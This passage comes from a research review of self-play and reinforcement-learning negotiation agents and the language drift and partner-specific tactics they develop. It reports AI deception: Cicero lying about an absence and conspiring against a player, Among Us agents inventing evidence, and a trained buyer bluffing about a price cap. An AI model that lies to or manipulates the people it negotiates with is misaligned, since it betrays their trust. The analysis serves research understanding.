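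The value filter also affected when Cicero spoke. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), when Cicero planned to betray a player, its candidate messages were honest about the plan, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. An attentive opponent could learn to read silence as a warning, even though every message Cicero sent was in normal English.

Tying messages to plans didn't make Cicero reliably honest either. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes its creators' description of it as "largely honest" and cites a game in which Cicero, as France, conspired with Germany to trick England. Cicero replanned after every message, so it could also make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan. It once explained an absence with a lie that implied it had a girlfriend. Intents covered only orders in the game, so they could not prevent such a lie.

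#### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. An average player in a seven-player game scores about 14%.

The league did not include a version of Cicero trained without human data, so the result alone doesn't show how much the data helped. The best comparison comes from the game without messages, where Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play with piKL, with all copies learning. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. DORA had done better with agents that played like people when its self-play started from an imitation model, but its play still moved away from human conventions.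 In a game like this, human data seems to be needed throughout training, for the moves as well as the words.

### Whether a separate strategy can persuade

One objection to this design is that persuasion depends on wording. The Craigslist manager can learn to propose $35, but it cannot learn whether to mention a sick mother or the lamp's condition, because the generator determines that. Cicero's intents specify only orders, which Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge restricted its ability to ask questions, explain its actions or reveal information strategically. They considered richer intents, but these were harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to select.

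One argument for this design is that the outcome of many deals depends on the terms. A buyer who can pay $35 may accept that price however the seller phrases the offer, and one who can pay only $30 will refuse it. One player changed their mind because Cicero's messages described better targets than the territory in dispute. The planner found the moves, and the dialogue model only had to describe them clearly.

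*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. In 24 games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games, though it also held 59% of the places. Before each round of talks, the researchers recorded what every player intended to do. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

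This supports the objection, but distrust may explain part of the difference. The players knew that some opponents were bots and became good at identifying them. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although the researchers detected fewer broken commitments by Cicero. In the original league, the researchers had not told players which games included Cicero. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some players in earlier experiments had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

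Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Messages reduced to game actions were the most useful kind, but they gained a player only 0.2 supply centres, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero evidently won mainly through its choice of moves. But copies of Cicero plan in the same way, so they may need messages less than Cicero and a human player would.

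The persuasion objection also assumes that an agent that controls its words would learn to persuade, but the word-based agents in these experiments mostly learned to repeat themselves until a frozen partner gave in. Latent actions are a possible compromise, since a code can affect how the agent asks as well as what it asks for, but the results for latent actions come only from simulated partners.

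### Binding offers in a separate field

Negotiation systems built on large language models often put binding offers in a structured field and leave the rest of the conversation as free text. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues gave models separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. They point out that a price in free text may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. Separate commands allow a program to record exactly what each side offered and accepted.

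The structured offer field prevents semantic drift in the terms it contains. If two agents swap the meanings of "hats" and "balls" in their messages, a structured offer of two hats still means two hats. The negotiation software fixes that meaning, so reward training cannot change it. Terms outside the field can still drift. If the field records only a price, for example, the agents can develop private meanings for "delivery included" or "final offer".

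Structured offers do not prevent pragmatic drift either. Two agents that learn together might start using prices that end in 7 to signal that they will make no further concessions. A person who receives an offer of $37 would understand the price but miss the signal.

The free text can still become garbled. The Facebook bots' English broke down even though they stated their final division separately from their messages. Moving every offer into a field makes the score depend even less on the text, so the text needs its own language anchor. A message can also contradict the offer entered with it, as when an agent writes "I can do $30" but enters $35. A developer could check each message against its offer, but Cicero's filter for a similar kind of contradiction missed about a third of the cases.

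## Whether large language models still drift in self-play

The Facebook imitation model learned all its English from a few thousand short conversations about books, hats and balls, whereas a large language model learns from a vast range of text before self-play. Two copies of a large language model could still score as well with a private code as with English, but they start much further from such a code. In the signalling game with "hat" and "ball", a pair that rarely swapped the words tended to settle back into English, and a fluent model should rarely swap them.

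Experiments only partly support this. One model kept writing in English through ten rounds of bargaining self-play in which both copies learned, but it developed a private convention when the researchers changed the scoring. In another game, a smaller model stopped writing English altogether.

### Ten rounds with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues ran the main test on Deal or No Deal, using GPT-3.5, the most capable model that the public could fine-tune at the time. They gave it only the rules and its own item values. The main runs used no human bargaining data and no sample dialogues, because in early tests the model had copied the tactics of any samples in its prompt. Each round of training had three steps:

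1. Two copies of the current model play 500 games. This produces 1,000 records, one from each player's side of each game.
2. The researchers calculate the average score and keep only the records that beat it.
3. They fine-tune the model to imitate those records, and the new version plays both sides in the next round.

Both copies therefore learned in step. This method, filtered behaviour cloning, uses the score only to select which records the model imitates. A record that scored 9 counts no more than one that barely beat the average, and the model never trains directly against a bad record, as it would under REINFORCE.

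The table shows self-play results before and after ten rounds. In the cooperative version, each player earns the sum of both players' points.

| | Original game, before | Original game, after | Cooperative game, before | Cooperative game, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Agreement rate | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Games with a Pareto-optimal deal | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
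| Inconsistent messages | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The highest possible averages are 7.5 in the original game and 15 in the cooperative one. GPT-3.5 started far below them because it invented items, misstated its own values and entered divisions that contradicted the conversation. Ten other prompts for the original game produced averages of only 0.18 to 0.52, so the wording of the instructions did not cause the low scores. GPT-4, without any training on the game, averaged 4.3 in the original game and 8.8 in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues attribute most of GPT-3.5's improvement to following the rules and keeping track of the items, and found little evidence that its strategy improved.

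This starting point probably helped protect the model's English. A player that names the items it wants and then claims those items will reach more deals than one that loses track of them, so the early rounds rewarded using words literally.

The researchers counted inconsistent messages by having GPT-4 mark any message or proposal in which a player lied about an item's value, asked for items that did not exist or contradicted what the players had agreed. They checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4's labels on 92%. If the copies had swapped the meanings of "book" and "hats", their final proposals would have contradicted their words, and GPT-4 should have marked them. The fall from 27% to 6% is therefore good evidence against widespread semantic drift in the item names. It is weaker evidence against pragmatic drift, because a private meaning for "please" need not contradict anything.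 The count also includes both bluffs and mistakes, so part of the fall may be due to less bluffing.

Conversations in the original game became shorter and used fewer different words. Those in the cooperative game grew much longer, and their vocabulary stayed about the same or grew. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments in the original game often broke down and ended without a deal, so the filter removed them, while cooperative players gained by telling each other everything. Neither change is language drift by itself, since 500 short conversations will contain fewer different words than 500 long ones even if the style is the same.

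### Why the English survived

Liao and colleagues offer three possible reasons why training did not break the model's English. Ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to adapt to each other's quirks. A better language model may be more robust to self-play in general. Because a large model has learned from text by many people, playing against its copy may resemble playing against a varied population.

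Some arithmetic supports the first explanation. Suppose an odd habit appears in one record in 1,000, and the filter keeps 60% of the records with the habit and 50% of the others. If fine-tuning reproduced the kept records exactly, the odds of the habit would grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. The habit would appear in about 0.6% of records after ten rounds, which would be easy to miss, and in about 60% after forty.

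But the filter was much stricter at the start. Only about 34 of the first 500 games (6.8%) ended in a deal, so at most about 68 of the 1,000 records could beat the average. A habit that all of those records shared could have become almost 15 times as common in a single round. The ten rounds also came to 5,000 games, more than the 4,086 simulated conversations in Facebook's published experiment. The experiments differed in that the GPT-3.5 copies met a changed partner only once every 500 games.

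The researchers could not test the second explanation by comparing models, because the two open-weight models they also tried, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored too rarely in the first round to learn anything. The third explanation is also untested. The shrinking vocabulary in the original game is mild evidence against it, since a varied population should not converge so quickly.

Their own zero-sum experiment is a better test of all three, because it used the same model and the same basic method.

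### A private convention under zero-sum scoring

In the zero-sum version, each player earns its own points minus the other's. At first, so few games had a positive score that Liao and colleagues also kept records from games that ended in a deal worth zero to both sides. The copies learned to reach agreements with each other, but they did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

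The cause was a private convention in which the model entered the items the other player should receive, although the rules told each player to enter the items it would receive itself. Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls, and the players agree that A gets the hats and one ball. A then enters the book and two balls, and B enters the hats and one ball. The entries add up to the whole pool, so the software accepts them and gives each player the other's share. A person in B's place, following the rules, would also enter the book and two balls, and both players would score zero because they had claimed the same items.

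The scoring helps explain why this convention survived only in the zero-sum version. Under the original rules, the agreed deal is worth 7 points to A and 8 to B. If each agent enters the other's share, A receives the book and two balls, worth 3 points, and B receives the hats and one ball, worth 2. Both score lower, so the filter selects against the habit. Under zero-sum scoring, the correct entries give A −1 and B +1, while the reversed entries give A +1 and B −1. In both cases the average is zero and one record beats it, so the filter does not favor the correct entries.

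Liao and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation. Few zero-sum games ended in agreement, so the model had few successes to imitate, and some of those came from reversed entries.

This is semantic drift, although the sentences stayed readable. A structured field can fix how the software handles an entry, but two copies that learn together can still change how their entries relate to their messages. The paper reports no model trained for more than ten rounds, so the convention must have appeared within that time. Therefore, neither a short run nor a fluent starting model can alone explain why the English stayed intact in the other two versions.

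### Silence in Among Us

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report worse breakdowns in a game that involves persuasion but no bargaining. In their version of Among Us, four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, each surviving player speaks twice, then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter.

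Each crewmate was a copy of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and learned the game without human examples. The researchers rewarded winning and completing tasks, and separately trained the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard. In the full version, a speaker also earned a reward when its message raised the probabilities its teammates gave to the true imposter. For example, if three teammates' probabilities rose from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker earned the total increase, 0.5. Crewmates trained in the full version won twice as often as those with ordinary reward training. Most of the gain came from the training to identify imposters, and only a small part came from the reward for speaking. That reward applied to any message that raised the probabilities, and the crewmates sometimes invented evidence.

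The crewmates' language broke down in three ways during development. First, when the KL penalty was too weak, every version trained with reward began to write random text after a few iterations. The crewmates also stopped improving, so the random text was apparently not a useful code. The researchers tuned the weight of the penalty, with the original RWKV as the reference model, until the crewmates kept writing English.

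Second, when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking and sent only blank lines. That left the imposter as the only one talking, and the crewmates voted out whoever had spoken. At first they won nearly every game this way. This convention is pragmatic drift, since speaking had come to mean "I am the imposter". It is also a degenerate tactic, since an imposter could defeat it by keeping quiet. The crewmates also learned to stand together in the starting room and vote out anyone who left, which involved no language.

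A KL penalty may do little to prevent silence, even if it is strong enough to rule out random words. Suppose the reference model begins a message with a blank line 1% of the time. An agent that always does so, and then stops, adds a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. A message of 20 random words, each with a reference probability of one in 1,000, adds 20 × log 1,000, or about 138.

Sarkar and colleagues removed both conventions by freezing one of the four crewmates. The frozen crewmate was a version of the model that had learned to identify imposters but had no reward training, so it did not adopt its teammates' new habits. If it spoke, a teammate who voted out every speaker could eject an innocent crewmate. Facebook had frozen the agent's only partner, whereas here freezing one teammate was enough, and the others could keep learning together.

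In the third failure, the crewmates wrote game commands in the middle of discussions. The same parameters produced both commands and speech, so rewarding a command during play also made it more likely during discussion. The researchers countered this by training the model to predict the game's next description. This acts as a language anchor that needs no human dialogue, because the game writes the descriptions in English. It also led the crewmates to often speak in sentences that resembled the game's reports, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)".

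### Empty reasoning and identical results

More recent self-play experiments have included bargaining among other games. The breakdowns they report are mostly a loss of variety or content, with no sign of a new code.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation to improve their general reasoning. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. A single set of parameters played both sides, so both copies learned, and the model wrote out private reasoning before each move. In runs without one component of the method, the models gradually stopped writing any reasoning after about 200 training steps, which the researchers call "thinking collapse".

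The missing component was a separate running average of scores for each game and role. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. If training compares both with a shared average of zero, a typical game makes everything the first player wrote more probable and everything the second player wrote less probable, whether or not the words helped. These changes cancel out over many games, but they make each update noisier. With separate averages, the first player's win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and its loss as −1.4, while the second player's win counts as 1.4 and its loss as −0.6.

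Liu and colleagues found that this correction kept the reasoning from collapsing. The collapse is not language drift in the usual sense, because the partner never sees the reasoning and an empty text is not a code. It does fit the earlier explanation for the Facebook bots' repetition, that words with little effect on the score vary randomly in frequency. But random variation alone would not explain why the reasoning shrank to nothing rather than growing longer.

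A year later, *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a different collapse even with separate averages for each role. The experiments used a trading game with five resources, a word game and Two Dollar, in which the players divide $2.00 while following secret instructions, such as a minimum amount to accept. Both copies learned in all three games. In Two Dollar, the player with the larger payoff earns +1 and the other earns −1, while both earn zero if they split the money equally or run out of turns. A split of $1.01 to $0.99 therefore earns the winner as much as taking everything, and failing to agree earns the same as an equal split. These rewards make the game a contest and remove most of the reason to reach a deal.

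As training went on, nearly every game came to have the same result. The researchers measured this with entropy, calculated from the shares p of wins, draws and losses:

H = −(1/log 3) Σ p log p

H is 1 when the three results are equally common and 0 when one result always occurs. If 98% of games are draws and wins and losses make up 1% each, H is about 0.10. In the runs with earlier methods, H rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. When every game ends the same way, each score equals the running average, so the difference the model learns from is zero.

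The problem didn't show up in the usual training metrics. In the trading game, conversations grew longer and the average reward rose, while the model won fewer and fewer games against a fixed Gemini model it hadn't trained with. Players' rewards cancel out in a zero-sum game, so the rise presumably came from fewer formatting errors, each of which carried a 1.5-point penalty.

The remedy, which the researchers call DEPT, detects when results have stopped varying and then changes what counts as a good score. It keeps two running averages for each role. The fast one gives half its weight to the newest result and the slow one only 5%, so a gap between them shows that the scores are still changing. The strength of the intervention is

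λ = (1 − tanh|b_fast − b_slow|) √(1 − H)

where b_fast and b_slow are the two averages. λ approaches 1 only when the scores are steady and nearly all the results are the same. The method then compares the most common result with the highest value that the fast average has ever reached, and all other results with the lowest.

Suppose 98% of games are draws, both averages are zero, and the fast average has ranged between −0.4 and 0.4. Then λ is about 0.95. A draw, which would normally have no effect, counts as 0 − 0.95 × 0.4 = −0.38, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. A rare win counts as 1.38 instead of 1, and a rare loss as −0.62 instead of −1. These adjustments push the model to try something else, but the formula doesn't directly favour better bargaining.

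Wang and colleagues tested the trained models against GPT-5.1 and two smaller Gemini models. Averaged over these partners, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won 32% of trading games and 34% of Two Dollar games, compared with 17% and 28% for the method from *SPIRAL*. The researchers tested the older methods at their best point, before they deteriorated, so the gap in the trading game would probably have been wider at the end of training.

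These results provide little evidence about whether the models' English drifted. The runs would have been a good test for drift, since they lasted 400 steps without a KL penalty. The researchers measured how similar the models' moves were in meaning and found that DEPT produced more variety, but this measure doesn't show whether the messages were in understandable English. DEPT's wins against other companies' models suggest that its moves remained usable, though in the trading game a player can win through formal offers and acceptances while writing little else.

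### Repeated negotiation without training

Agents that meet repeatedly could also develop private habits without any training. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), groups of five coding agents rebuilt computer programs while sharing one machine to run their code. Before each turn on the machine, the agents stated how long they needed and bid for a place in the queue. They could negotiate in private before voting on the order. They worked through up to four tasks in a row and kept notes from one to the next. The study describes no updates to the models' weights, so the agents could change only through the text they carried forward.

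The agents' behaviour changed a great deal. When agents based on GLM-5.3 kept their memory, they traded favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%, but they did neither without it. One agent proposed settling ties in order of task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. In runs where agents could revise their bids, the share of contributions that made or cited such a rule rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third.

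Kumar and colleagues compared the words and three-word sequences that the agents used over time and found that they barely changed. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to 12%, but this is not necessarily drift, because people who keep discussing the same subject also run out of new words. The comparison is weak evidence about the agents' messages because it used their private reasoning. Like other word counts, it would also miss semantic drift.

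Still, where agents store a convention may affect whether outsiders can read it. The coding agents had to write their conventions down to remember them, so an outsider could read the rule about task numbers. The silent crewmates in Among Us stored their convention in their parameters, and nothing required them to put it into words. Repetition alone did not noticeably change the coding agents' phrasing over four tasks, though longer runs might.

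### Which conditions lead to drift

The strongest evidence links drift to joint updates. Sarkar and colleagues stopped agents from falling silent by freezing one teammate, and the reversed proposals in Liao and colleagues' study required both copies to adopt the same habit. But GPT-3.5 kept its English when it learned jointly in the original and cooperative games. Joint learning allows a private convention to spread, while the scoring rules determine whether using it lowers the players' scores. When reversed entries gave both players worse items, the convention did not take hold.

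The evidence for a language anchor is less consistent. The Among Us crewmates wrote random text when the KL penalty was too weak, while Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty and reported no such breakdown. The two results do not conflict, because Wang and colleagues' models were larger and played different games, and their English was not tested directly. GPT-3.5 also trained without a KL penalty, but filtered behaviour cloning offers some protection because the model imitated only text it had already written, in conversations that had succeeded as a whole.

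None of these experiments varied the strength of the reward alone, but tuning a KL penalty has nearly the same effect. The formula for the best possible agent contains the reward r and the penalty's weight β only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The random text in Among Us therefore shows what can happen when the reward is too strong relative to the penalty. Smaller updates can also do harm, as Liao and colleagues found in early trials, where OpenAI's default learning-rate setting, a quarter of the one they finally used, made GPT-3.5's output much worse.

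Length of training is the hardest condition to judge, because the failures appeared after "a few iterations" in one study and 200 steps in another, and these units are not comparable. Scores can also stop improving with more practice. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 human games and then added three rounds of self-play, its score against its copy was 5.3 before self-play and 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 after each round. Once a model knows the rules, the filter has fewer real mistakes to remove, and chance differences between records may have more influence on what the model imitates. In the ten-round run, GPT-3.5 spent much of its training learning to play at all, so its readable English at the end is weak evidence about what a hundred rounds would do to a model that already plays well.

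## Tactics that work only on the training partner

Degenerate tactics are tactics that succeed only against the training partner. Like private codes, they arise because the training score depends only on how that partner responds. A developer has to test the agent with a different partner to find them, because checking the agent's grammar or vocabulary won't reveal them.

### A demand game over ten points

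Suppose two players are dividing 10 points. One announces how many it demands, then the other does the same. If the demands total 10 or less, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is stable. If the demands are 8 and 2, a speaker who changes their demand alone does worse. The first would get less by asking for 7 and nothing by asking for 9, and the second would get less by asking for 1 and nothing by asking for 3. The same is true of 5 and 5 or 3 and 7, so stability doesn't determine which pair the speakers will settle on.

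Now suppose two copies of an agent play each other, both learning and each speaking first in half the games. Early in training, the second speaker will sometimes answer a demand for 8 by asking for 2. If it does so more than 62.5% of the time, demanding 8 earns the first speaker more than 5 points on average, which beats a safe equal split. The second speaker gets 2 points by giving in and nothing by refusing, so training makes it give in more often. The copies can therefore settle on a rule that the first speaker takes 8. Since each speaks first half the time, each averages 5 points, the same as if they always split equally, so the problem doesn't show up in the average score.

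An agent may learn in self-play that the first speaker gets 8 of the 10 points and the second gets 2. A person offered 2 points may refuse, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. If half of people refuse, the agent averages 4 points when it speaks first. It may do even worse when it speaks second, because it might answer a person's demand for 5 by asking for only 2, which leaves 3 points unclaimed.

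If 80% of people accepted, however, demanding 8 points would earn an average of 6.4 and would be a good tactic for a first speaker. Whether the demand is degenerate therefore depends on how partners outside training respond to it.

### Hard bargaining, bluffs and simulator errors

A low score against a new partner does not prove that a tactic is degenerate, because the new partner may be tougher for everybody. It helps to compare the trained agent with the untrained one against the same partner. Write V(a, q) for agent a's average score against partner q over all games. The gain from training, when the agent meets q, is

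G(q) = V(trained, q) − V(untrained, q)

A degenerate tactic gains the agent a lot against its training partner, but gains little or nothing, or even loses, against other competent partners. Hard bargaining helps the agent against most partners, although it may lose some deals.

A bluff works only if the partner believes something false. A bluff is degenerate if only the training partner is gullible enough to believe it. If people believe it just as readily, it is dishonest but not degenerate.

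An agent can also score points from errors in the simulation. A program playing the seller might misread a number and sell below its own cost, or the scoring software might record the wrong price. These outcomes break the rules of the game, whereas a degenerate tactic can work entirely within them, such as repeating a demand because the partner always gives in the third time. A developer can fix a scoring error in the software, but needs a different partner to prevent foolish concessions that the rules allow.

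### The tactics of 2017

Lewis and colleagues described three habits of the Facebook agents trained to pursue reward. In the first, an agent rephrased the same demand every turn. This worked better on the frozen imitation model than on people, who often walked away, though it sometimes succeeded with a person. In one game, the agent wanted the book and the only hat, which were worth all 10 of its points. The person refused and asked for the book, worth 3 points to them. When the agent rephrased its demand, the person realised that the deal would leave them all three balls, worth 6 points, and accepted. The tactic failed on average because most repeated demands suited the other side less well.

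The agents also began some messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this came from the human dialogues, in which "I agree" usually appears near the end and rarely leads to more bargaining. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that the negotiation is almost over, so an agent that relies on the model will predict that its counter-offer will succeed. If this explanation is right, the tactic is degenerate, because a person reads the rest of the message. It is also close to pragmatic drift, since "deal" no longer signals acceptance. The researchers did not measure how much the tactic affected scores.

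The third habit was to feign interest in a worthless item and later give it up as a concession. In the published example, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books worth nothing to it. When the person refused, it said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 to the person's 6. Because this tactic worked on a person, it is a bluff rather than a degenerate tactic. The bluff may not have been necessary, though, since the person might have accepted the same deal at the start.

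### A buyer that learned to open low

Several studies from 2026 train one language model to bargain against another whose parameters stay fixed. This is not strictly self-play, because the agent never faces its current self, but the agent can still adapt to its partner's weaknesses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to haggle over products from Amazon. (The lead author is not the Liu who led *SPIRAL*.) The seller was a frozen copy of the model that the buyer started from, so the arrangement resembles Facebook's published experiment. The buyer knows its budget, B, and the seller knows its cost, C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

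R = (B − P) / |B − C|

For a cologne with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, the buyer scores zero at a price of $56 and 26/32.76, or about 0.79, at a price of $30. A negotiation without a deal scores zero. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, the game ends and it scores −1.

The buyer trained for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each. Before training, it usually opened close to its budget. During the first 12 iterations, its opening offers fell sharply, and it captured more of the bargaining range in the deals it made. Between iterations 12 and 20, its offers became so low that the seller often walked away, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the share recovered. After iteration 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still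 ended in a deal.

The deadlock may have taught the buyer to make concessions, which the agents of 2017 and 2018 could not learn from partners that gave in to repeated demands. This seller often refused, so an unrealistic demand scored zero.

Liu and colleagues also had software intercept the seller's turn if the seller accepted a price below its cost or broke the message format, so that the buyer could not learn to profit from these mistakes. A published transcript suggests this precaution was sensible. When the buyer offers $25 for the cologne, the seller's private reasoning first treats $25 as less than its cost of $23.24 and then corrects itself. Such a seller could easily make the opposite mistake and accept a price below its cost, thinking it was above. Without the rule, the buyer might have learned to confuse the seller about numbers, which would be of little use with a competent seller.

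The researchers then tested the buyer on new products, against both its training seller and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that it had never met.

| Buyer | Reward against training seller | Agreement rate | Reward against GPT-5.4 | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 30B model | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Trained 30B model | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

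With the unseen seller, the trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, and GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell from 0.40 to 0.18. The trained buyer earned about twice as much as GPT-5.4 with both sellers, so its reward fell mostly because the unseen seller was tougher.

The gain from training was 0.75 against the training seller and 0.68 against GPT-5.4, but part of each gain came from avoiding the one-point penalty for exceeding the budget. The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 10.4% of games against the training seller and 32.4% against GPT-5.4. Without those penalties, the gains would be about 0.65 and 0.36. The buyer's bargaining skill therefore carried over less completely than its ability to stay within budget, but well enough that its tactics don't count as degenerate.

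A quarter of the trained buyer's games with GPT-5.4 still ended without a deal, compared with fewer than a tenth when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. This combination of higher average rewards and more failures fits hard bargaining. One of the published figures must be wrong, because Liu and colleagues also give 0.41 as the buyer's average share in completed deals, which would make its average over all games lower than the one they report.

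The buyer earned 0.70 against sellers instructed to beg, 0.50 against those instructed to insult it and 0.12 against those instructed to refuse almost everything, more than any other buyer tested. These sellers were the same model as the training seller with different instructions, so the results show more about how the buyer handles a change in attitude than about how it handles a new partner.

### Whether the buyer learned to persuade

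Liu and colleagues attribute the final stage of training to "advanced persuasion". They infer this from the results, in which the buyer made lower opening offers without losing deals, and from a comparison of two transcripts about the same cologne.

In the first negotiation, the untrained buyer offers $50. The seller says it will accept $60, and the buyer offers $56 while revealing that this is its maximum. In the second, the trained buyer says it has a tight budget and offers $10. The seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, which it calls fair, and the seller asks for $35. The buyer then offers $30 and says it can go no higher, and the seller accepts.

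The seller named $30 as its minimum in its first reply, when the buyer had argued only that its budget was tight. The low opening offer may have led the seller to reveal a price it would accept, and the buyer then only had to return to that price. The transcript contains no reason to value the cologne less, such as a competing product or a flaw.

The seller's private reasoning gives some evidence of persuasion. Before accepting, the seller notes that the buyer has capped its offer at $30. The buyer was bluffing, since it could have paid up to $56, and the seller apparently believed the cap was real. But the seller also gives its profit margin as a reason for accepting, and it might have accepted an offer of $30 without the bluff.

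The researchers would need another experiment to separate the effect of the buyer's words from that of its prices. They could keep the trained buyer's offers but replace its messages with a neutral sentence, such as "My offer is $30". If the seller conceded just as much, that would mean the buyer had learned when to offer each price, not how to persuade. Liu and colleagues report no such test. The lengths of the conversations don't show whether the words mattered either. In their main account, the researchers write that conversations grew longer during the final stage, but in a breakdown of the games in which a deal was possible, they describe the lengths as settling below their earlier peak.

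Even if "I can go no higher" works on this seller, it might not work repeatedly on the same person. Someone who has seen the buyer raise a "final" offer has reason to doubt the next one. Each training game involved a single purchase and the seller remembered nothing afterwards, so losing credibility in one game never hurt the buyer in later ones.

Low opening offers appeared in other work too. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a method called SocialRL. The games included Deal or No Deal, haggling over Craigslist items and four others. After training, 78% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target price, up from 3%. A buyer that opens at its target has no room to concede, so learning to open lower is basic competence rather than a sign of a degenerate tactic.

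Hard openings also did well in a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five leading language models. In 15,000 negotiations, the most successful model opened far from its limit and then made measured concessions. It gained the largest share of the available gains and reached agreement most often, while the models that conceded quickly did poorly as buyers on both measures. This suggests that tough opening offers work on a range of language models if concessions follow.

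A tactic may also fail because it depends on the game. In SocialRL, Hua and colleagues tested each trained model on all six games and found that training on one game helped with games of a similar structure, while training on the structurally isolated games did not help with others. An agent that bargains well over prices with many partners may therefore still lack useful tactics for dividing several items.

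### Imitation and reward pulling in opposite directions

Bergemann and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the models imitated negotiations in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. In the second, they negotiated against a fixed copy of GPT-4.1 and learned from reward. The researchers then tested the models against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which was not used in training.

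The surplus share below is the portion of the gap between the two sides' limits that the trained model captured in completed deals. If a buyer will pay up to $1,200 and a seller will take no less than $900, a price of $1,050 gives each of them 50%.

| Measure | Test partner | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share, 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
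| Surplus share, 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Agreement rate, 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Agreement rate, 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in every comparison but usually lowered the agreement rate, and reward training reversed both changes. Only the 8-billion-parameter buyer reached agreement more often after imitation, because it had been so weak before. Its agreement rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8%.

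The imitation results carried over to o3-mini, so by copying another model's games, the models learned something more general than how to beat a particular partner. They also learned to scale their offers to the item's value. Before training, the buyers did much worse on cheap items than on expensive ones, and imitation removed most of that difference.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the second stage to how they scored outcomes. Any profitable deal earned a reward, while walking away earned nothing, even when no profitable deal existed. Accepting a deal at a loss also earned nothing, so it scored no worse than a sensible refusal, which encouraged the models to close deals.

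Closing more deals was reasonable for the 14-billion-parameter seller because it raised the seller's average share of the surplus. After imitation, the seller captured 51% to 68% of the surplus, depending on the item's value, but only in half of its games with GPT-4.1, so it averaged at most about 34% over all games. After reward training, it captured 40.2% in nearly every game, or about 40% overall.

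The explanation fits the 8-billion-parameter buyer less well. After imitation, it averaged about 28% of the surplus over all its games with GPT-4.1 (69.8% of 40.8%). After reward training, it captured only 20.4% in completed deals, so its average over all games could not have been higher than that. Reward training had made it worse at getting a good price from its training partner, whereas a degenerate tactic would have done well against that partner. The full reward gave up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, compared with at most 1 point for the price, so the buyer may have improved on those parts at the expense of the price.

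### One bad run out of nine

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, give the clearest recent example of a tactic that worked on the training partners. They trained models of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. Each turn, the seller wrote two or three sentences of prose and separate code listing its proposed terms. The buyer read the prose and the current list of terms but not the code.

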